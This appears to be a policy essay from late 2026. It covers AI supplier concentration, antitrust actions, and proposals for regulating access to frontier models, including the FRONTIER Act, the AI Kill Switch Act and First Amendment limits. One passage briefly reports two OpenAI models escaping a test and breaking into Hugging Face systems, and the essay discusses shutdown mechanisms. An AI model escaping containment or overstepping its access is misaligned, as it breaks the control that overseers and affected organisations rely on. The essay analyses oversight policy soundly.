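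The government has given mixed signals about whether it considers Anthropic a security risk. According to RUSI, Trump said after the G7 summit in June that the company was no longer a national security threat. In September, after Judge Lin's ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk for the department and the defence industry (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*).

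The main effect on safety may be to change which suppliers the military uses. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors that had never raised its concerns. If the Pentagon approves only suppliers that accept every lawful use, a developer that finds its model unsafe for some task has a strong financial reason to keep quiet. In principle, Congress should set limits on surveillance and weapons, not a company's terms of service. But Congress had not set the limits Anthropic wanted, and removing the supplier that asked for them did not make such a law more likely.

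### Market shares and the number of suppliers

The most widely quoted market shares come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Its July 2025 survey gave Anthropic 32% of business API use. Besanson reports the same shares for Anthropic and the other companies in spring 2026, so his numbers probably describe the market about a year earlier.

In December 2025 Menlo estimated that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on models through APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those shares are detailed enough to put limits on the HHI. The three largest sellers contribute

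40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770

and the remaining 12% adds almost nothing if many small sellers share it, or 144 points if one seller has it all. The index was therefore between 2,770 and 2,914, well above the 1,800-point threshold in the US merger guidelines. Anthropic's rise since July is harder to interpret, because the earlier figures measured use and the later ones measured spending. Anthropic charged relatively high prices, which would make its share of spending larger than its share of use. Neither survey fully captures open models that companies run themselves.

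Menlo's July survey also found that only 11% of the companies had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Menlo has a reason to publish figures that favor Anthropic, but a low rate of switching is less convenient for a firm that funds challengers. It is also what one would expect from the insurance broker's arithmetic.

Counts of models per company can make access seem less restricted than it is. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that 37% of their companies used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. DoorDash has approved 25 families of models. But a company can get five models from two suppliers, and it can use different ones for customer service, programming and office work without giving any employee a choice. Measuring how restricted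 people are would require counting the models available to each worker for a given task.

Large firms are probably also overrepresented. DoorDash has engineers who can compare models, so approving each additional one takes little extra work. The broker has three people in security, and reviewing one more supplier could take up most of their month.

### What competition authorities have done

Competition authorities have looked more closely at the partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies than at workplace defaults. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it more expensive for developers to change cloud provider and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers, but they did not accuse anyone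 of breaking the law. In March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could not review the Microsoft partnership as a merger, because Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had not grown into control.

In the US case against Google, Judge Mehta barred the company in September 2025 from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app, but let it keep paying for default placement. That December he limited default contracts to one year, and Google appealed in January 2026. One-year contracts give rivals regular chances to bid, but they don't make users more likely to change the default. It is less clear whether the order covers a deal like Apple's, in which Google's model runs under another company's name.

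In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta's decision to keep other companies' general-purpose chatbots off WhatsApp's business service, where Meta offers its own assistant. Later that month Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the policy in Italy while the authority investigated. The case resembles Windsurf's because Meta controls a service its competitors depend on. It is easier for a regulator to handle, though, because Meta applied a written policy to a whole class of rivals, whereas Anthropic made a decision about one customer and reversed it within weeks, long before most investigations would have started.

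### Whether fewer suppliers make oversight easier

Standardising on a few suppliers has a safety benefit. A security team can properly monitor one assistant, but may not know what staff are typing into twelve. Outside evaluators face the same problem on a larger scale. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and no evaluator could place that many inside each of fifty developers. When three companies supply most of the market and one of them repairs a flaw that an evaluator found, the repair protects a very large number of customers at once.

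The drawback is that a supplier's failure affects all its customers at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals divide themselves equally among suppliers, each with an independent 5% chance of a serious failure in a given year.

| Number of suppliers | Hospitals affected by one failure | Chance of at least one failure in a year | Average number affected per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| 5 | 200 | 23% | 50 |
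| 20 | 50 | 64% | 50 |

The average is the same in every row. With more suppliers, failures happen more often but are smaller. Whether this is better depends on how the harm grows with the number of users affected at once. If 200 hospitals lose their AI systems, the other 800 can take some of their patients, but if all 1,000 lose them, no hospital is left to take patients from the others. For a tool that drafts marketing emails, it makes little difference whether the failures happen at the same time.

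Better oversight could make a single supplier preferable. If concentrating on one supplier let evaluators reduce its annual risk of failure from 5% to 2%, the average number of hospitals affected would fall from 50 to 20 a year, but all 1,000 would still be affected at once about every fifty years. People who favour few suppliers therefore assume that oversight substantially reduces the risk and that a total failure is bearable. There is little evidence for the first assumption because evaluators have worked inside these companies for only a short time.

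Adding suppliers also helps less than the table implies. In AISI's simulations of the July incident, other companies' models showed faults similar to those of Mythos 5. If developers train their models in similar ways, five suppliers may offer only as much protection as two or three independent ones. The suppliers also share cloud providers, and most are subject to orders from the same government.

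A company can get some protection by keeping a second supplier approved but mostly unused. For the insurance broker, this would require another $40,000 security review. Suppose its assistant saves each employee half an hour a day, worth $12,000 a day across the company. An interruption as long as Fable's in June, about twelve working days, would cost it $144,000. The second supplier would pay for itself within a year only if the chance of such an interruption were above 28%, and few managers would put it that high. The broker will therefore reasonably rely on one supplier. Other brokers will do the same, many of them with the same supplier, and none has a reason to consider the cost to customers if all these brokers stopped working in the same week.

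## Proposals for public rules on access

The developers and officials who decide who gets access to a model have little reason to explain their decisions to the people they turn away. A public rule could change that, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. Think tanks, members of Congress and two of the developers have proposed several. The proposals differ most on whether anyone should be able to stop a launch.

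### Published criteria for partners

The most modest proposal would keep Executive Order 14409. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes public criteria for trusted partners. The paper also proposes outside assessors for the classified test, because the NSA director both helps write the test and applies it.

The assessors would be federally funded research centres that already do classified work for the Pentagon, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. A centre would test the model on an isolated system and report that it exceeds the threshold, that it doesn't, or that the result is undetermined. The NSA director would still decide, but with the centre's evidence on file. Federal agencies already buy cloud services this way. An accredited assessor examines the service, and an official decides whether to accept the risk.

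Liu expects the testing to cost more in the first year, then $20 million to $50 million a year for 15 to 30 evaluations. That is between $0.7 million and $3.3 million per evaluation. The government would pay, so a small developer would only have to provide staff time.

These centres rely on money from the Pentagon rather than the developers, and the Pentagon has spent much of 2026 in court against Anthropic. Liu concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated". Lincoln Laboratory's engineers would probably test Claude honestly, but Anthropic might still want a way to appeal, and the plan doesn't include one.

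The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the partner criteria after public comment. Under the criteria the Federation of American Scientists suggests, an applicant would need to have a specific job in critical infrastructure that early access would help with, have enough security to protect the model, and log its use of the model. Its commercial gain would have to match the public benefit. Officials could choose a firm that is the developer's customer, but not for that reason.

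Liu cites as a precedent the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA set up in 2021 without publishing membership criteria. Its first members were mostly the largest cloud and security companies, and CISA's advisory committee later told the agency to explain how others could join. Five of those first members were among the eleven partners that Anthropic named for Project Glasswing in April, which suggests that officials and developers tend to choose the same companies when they have no written criteria.

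The test of commercial gain would again leave decisions to officials' discretion, because no official can easily weigh a bank's head start over its rivals against the value of safer payments. Giving access on the same day to every bank that meets the security standard would be simpler and would keep any of them from gaining on the others. The criteria would cost only about $2.5 million to write, and even with this weakness it is hard to think of a good argument against having them.

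### Whether a tester should have a veto

Third Way, a centre-left think tank, proposes compulsory testing of frontier models before release. Models that failed would stay off the market. Its paper *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) argues that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public and should do the same for frontier models. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get new models first. Decisions would have time limits and be reversible where possible, and evaluations would be as transparent as practical.

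Cars are a poor example because American carmakers certify their own cars, and the regulator tests some of them later and can order a recall. Medicines are a better example, but the Food and Drug Administration normally aims to review a new drug in ten months, and by then a frontier model may be two generations old. Sexton acknowledges that agencies can be slow, but he does not propose a deadline for the review or an appeal for a developer whose model fails.

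Sexton would give the job either to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, or to licensed private auditors called independent verification organisations. He wants to raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million. But CAISI answers to the Secretary of Commerce, who issued the June order against Anthropic. Sexton objects that the order depended on relationships instead of evidence, and he admits that a White House could misuse CAISI in the same way. His plan could give the same officials more power unless Congress also protected CAISI's director from dismissal.

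OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes requiring developers of the most capable models to submit them to CAISI for evaluation before release, once CAISI has enough staff. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the launch. The developer would publish the findings and explain what it had done about them. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could launch without penalty.

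The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that this requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to test their models. If CAISI could test twelve models a year and developers submitted twenty, eight would go on sale untested. Critics overlook that the deadline would keep a small lab from getting stuck in a queue behind Google.

OpenAI naturally prefers a tester that cannot block its releases, and it also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Publishing its findings would still give CAISI some power. Few companies would want to launch a week after a government laboratory announced that their safeguards didn't work, especially since OpenAI's plan would leave them liable for severe harm. A desperate company might launch anyway, so the plan also needs an emergency power.

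### Emergency powers in Congress

Two bills would create a public rule on access. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced one of them, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size. The bill's financial tests cover the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Added duties |
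|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish a safety framework, and pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier with access to records at any time |

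Developers could launch models without prior approval. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, sale or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington.

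Anthropic had no such protections in June, and the Act might not have given it any. The Act would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick said his reason was the risk from foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could apparently use the same export rule to restrict a model without a hearing.

Adam Conner's proposal for the Center for American Progress deals with this better. He accepts that the executive may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but he wants disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override to apply "regardless of the authority used". He wants these safeguards to cover open-weight models too. The override is weaker than it sounds, because Congress has been unable to cancel an executive action by its own vote since the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha*. It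 has to pass a law, which a president who supports the restriction can veto. Making restrictions expire after 90 days unless Congress extends them would restrain a president far more.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the other bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test and broken into systems at Hugging Face. According to Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), developers would have to keep the technical means to stop a model and cut off its users. The Department of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, from slowing a model down to shutting it off. The bill generally covers systems built with more than $100 million of computing, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Ignoring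 a shutdown order could cost a company $20 million a day.

Keeping a shutdown mechanism is reasonable for a model on the developer's own servers but impossible for downloaded copies. Unless the final rules made an exception, a covered company might therefore be unable to publish weights. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, a department other than Commerce could also order a shutdown under one bill that the other reserved for Commerce.

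Neither bill is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists Lieu's bill as in committee. In August, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the committee to amend the FRONTIER Act and vote on it in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that no AI bill had reached the House floor by 17 September. Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service, so the July terms may change.

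Both bills will expire when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will then control both chambers, which should help Trahan and Lieu get hearings. President Trump could still veto whatever passes.

### Who would check the developers

Supporters of regulation disagree about the FRONTIER Act's reliance on private verifiers. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favours private verifiers because licensed verifiers can adapt as testing methods quickly change, which a technical standard written into law cannot do. In comments published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date.

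Sexton objects that the labs would pay their own verifiers, and that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before launch whether a model is too dangerous to release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* adds that the bill would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The group also argues that no private market in verification exists yet, so the government should do the work first and hand it over gradually.

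That last argument is persuasive for the first few years. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, few enough for one government team to examine them all, and a company cannot choose a more lenient government. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, complains that the bill hardly establishes the office that would license the verifiers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) first mentions the Under Secretary in charge in a definition, as someone "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". This creates a political risk, because the Secretary, who can suspend a model, would also choose the official who licenses its examiners.

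### Amodei's outline and regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. He also suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would apply to the developer's own research, so it would not in itself keep the model from customers. Amodei opposes a general pause.

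David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry steers regulation to its own benefit. Established taxi owners, for example, have often supported limits on new taxi licences.

Sacks has a point about costs, which would weigh more heavily on smaller labs. Anthropic already has METR's evaluators in its offices and publishes risk reports, so it would pay little extra to obey a law requiring both. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the budget of a lab that spends $10 billion and 10% of the budget of one that spends $100 million.

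The charge fits the rest of the outline badly. A 90-day wait would shorten the leading lab's lead by up to three months, while a lab six months behind would have no much stronger model to delay. Anthropic lost two products to a government order in June, so it would have to be very confident of its influence to ask for a government power to block its training. Amodei could still be happy to accept a burden that also slowed OpenAI and Google, so his motives remain open to argument.

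It is easier to judge from a law's terms whether it would protect incumbents. If only companies that had spent $10 billion had to admit evaluators, no start-up would have to pay for them. Sacks's objection would then be much weaker. It would also apply at least as well to the administration's own secret framework, which the largest labs commented on in draft.

### Regulating companies instead of models

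Dean Ball, who criticised the summer's informal licensing, would rather regulate companies than approve models one by one. He and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that rules should apply to companies that spend very large sums on AI research, because the computing used to train a model is a poor guide to its danger. A model can become more capable after training if it has longer to reason. Many risks also arise inside the company before a model is released, from weak security or careless internal use.

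Events since then mostly support Ball's criticism. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between 9 June and 9 November. If each had needed a separate 30-day approval, the company would have waited for 90 of those 153 days, and officials would have had to decide whether a point release counts as a new model. The review for approval also comes at the end, long after the company has begun to use the model.

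But a well-run company can still make a model with a serious fault. SecureBio found one in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra within days, and no review of OpenAI's management would have caught it. It makes sense to use spending to decide which companies to regulate, and then to test their models as well. Ball also sees a role for private verifiers. Sexton cites Ball's April essay in *The Economist* for the argument that they could improve safety without American companies losing their lead.

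The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. A lab that had spent $3 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, because the higher tiers also require revenue. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which protects small labs from officials who want to regulate more of them. But as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, a growing number of dangerous models will fall below 10²⁶ operations, and only Congress could lower that threshold.

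| Proposal | Main requirement | Who decides | What is public | Appeal | Cost to a small developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | Voluntary test by outside assessors | NSA director | Partner criteria | None | Staff time |
| Third Way | Compulsory vetting before release | CAISI or licensed verifiers | As much as practicable | None described | A full review |
| Center for American Progress | Safeguards on any restriction | The executive, temporarily | Each restriction | Courts, perhaps Congress | Not specified |
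| FRONTIER Act | Reports, then audits for larger firms | Commerce Secretary, in emergencies | Reports and redacted audits | Hearing, then courts | One report per model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A working shutdown mechanism | Homeland Security | None mentioned by Lieu | None mentioned by Lieu | None below the revenue test |
| OpenAI | Compulsory test with a deadline | The developer | Findings and the response | No refusal to appeal | A test, if its model is among the most capable |

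### A small lab just above the threshold

Suppose a lab with 60 staff trains a model that is good at finding software flaws. All the figures in this example are invented. Training takes 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. On H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, that is about 76 million chip-hours, which cost $190 million at $2.50 an hour. The lab has spent $300 million in three years and earned $20 million. It has $24 million left and spends $200,000 a day, so its money will last 120 days.

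Under the present discretionary review, the lab cannot look up whether its model is covered, so it asks officials, who say it is. They take their 30 days, and then selected partners get the model for a period that no published rule limits. If that period lasts 13 days, as it did for OpenAI, the lab waits 43 days in total and spends $8.6 million, over a third of its cash. It could refuse the review and launch at once, but it would not know whether an export order would follow. If officials had said at the start that the model was not covered, the review would have cost the lab almost nothing.

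Third Way's plan would give the lab no choice about the review, but the lab would know about it before raising money. Suppose CAISI takes 30 days and defenders then have the model to themselves for another 30. The lab would spend $12 million, half its cash, over those 60 days. If CAISI instead decides after its 30 days that the model is not safe to release, the lab would have 90 days of money left to fix it and try again.

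The FRONTIER Act would treat this lab as a frontier developer but not a large one. The lab would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks. Three people, each paid $5,000 a week, could write it in six weeks for $90,000. They could finish before the training did, so the lab would launch on the day it had planned. The Kill Switch Act would not apply, because the lab earns far too little.

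| | Discretionary review | Third Way | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 43 days, with no upper limit | 60 days | None |
| Cost | $8.6 million | $12 million | $90,000 |
| Where officials have discretion | Coverage, partners and timing | Whether the model passes | Emergency orders only |

A 45-day provisional emergency order followed by a 90-day final one would last 135 days, and the lab would run out of money after 120. The right to a hearing would help only if the hearing came quickly, and Trahan's summary calls it "expedited" without giving a number of days. Ten days would be a sensible limit. The lab would face a similar danger under the present system, as Lutnick's order in June showed, and would get no hearing.

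The FRONTIER Act would be the cheapest system for the lab but the worst for everyone else, because nobody outside the company would have to test this model before it went on sale. A lab with 60 staff may well have tested it less thoroughly than Anthropic tested Mythos. OpenAI's version of the compulsory test would suit this case best if the government paid for it and had to finish within, say, 20 days. The lab could then submit a nearly finished model three weeks before its planned launch and lose little time.

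### Prior restraint

Any rule that makes a developer wait for permission may conflict with the First Amendment. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, in which the government blocks publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would harm national security.

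Some advance review is lawful. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court considered a state law that required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. It held that under such a system the censor must bear the burden of proof and must, within a short fixed time, either approve the film or go to court, where a judge must rule promptly.

Whether these rules protect an AI model depends on whether distributing one is speech. The closest cases concern encryption. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and export rules required him to get a licence. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the export rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First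 Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court held that a program for unlocking DVDs could be restricted because of what it did, even though its code was also expression. Weights look more like that program than like Bernstein's source code, because nobody can read a trillion weights the way programmers read source code, and people download them mainly to run them. A researcher who publishes weights so that others can study them has a better claim to protection, but a court might well accept that claim and still uphold a narrow rule about cyberattacks.

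A model that people use over the internet raises a different First Amendment question, because users want its answers, which are plainly words. Courts would probably uphold an order that stopped a model from writing working attack code, but almost certainly not one that held a model back for its political opinions. Conner worries that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release. The First Amendment would be most useful against such demands, but only if someone found out about them.

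If models count as speech, Third Way's vetting is the proposal most vulnerable to legal challenge, because it would forbid release until an official agreed, with no deadline or route to court. The FRONTIER Act does better by putting the burden on the Secretary and making orders expire. It still falls short of *Freedman*, because the developer rather than the government would have to go to court, and 45 days is a long time to wait for a judge. OpenAI's plan would impose only a short delay.

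A voluntary system could also be challenged under the First Amendment. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of objectionable books and asked for their "cooperation", reminding them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as unlawful censorship. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), it confirmed that officials may not threaten one company to suppress someone else's speech. A customer who lost access because of a White House request could try the same argument, but would have to prove that the request involved a threat.

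### Publishing weights in stages

The FRONTIER Act would also affect open models. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a change that can call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, even if the model is already on sale. A developer could therefore release a model in stages. It would first sell the model over the internet, then let customers retrain it, then let approved researchers examine the weights, and finally publish them. At each stage, it would look for dangers that the previous stage had exposed. The most testing should come before publication, because that is the only step nobody can reverse.

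The third stage carries a risk of leaks. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online. Researchers should therefore work on the developer's servers. Withholding weights also achieves little once an equally capable open model exists, so a sensible rule would then let the developer publish them.

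### Preparing for restrictions to fail

All these proposals try to control who has a dangerous ability. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think society should put more effort into withstanding the use of such abilities. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) calls this societal resilience and describes it as the most neglected defence against AI risks. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that keeping AI in a few hands creates single points of failure, because the protection disappears once one copy escapes or a rival catches up.

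Events in 2026 have largely proved them right about cyberattacks. Defenders' head start with Mythos Preview lasted only about five months, and their greatest shortage was of people to repair the flaws. Paying the maintainers of widely used software would have helped whether or not the restrictions held.

Their argument is weaker for biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but developing, testing and manufacturing a vaccine takes many months at best. With such a slow response, delaying criminals' access to a capable model by a year is worth considerable inconvenience to honest researchers. A government could reasonably restrict models more tightly for biology than for software, and use the extra time to prepare defences that work against any pathogen, such as better ventilation and stocks of masks.
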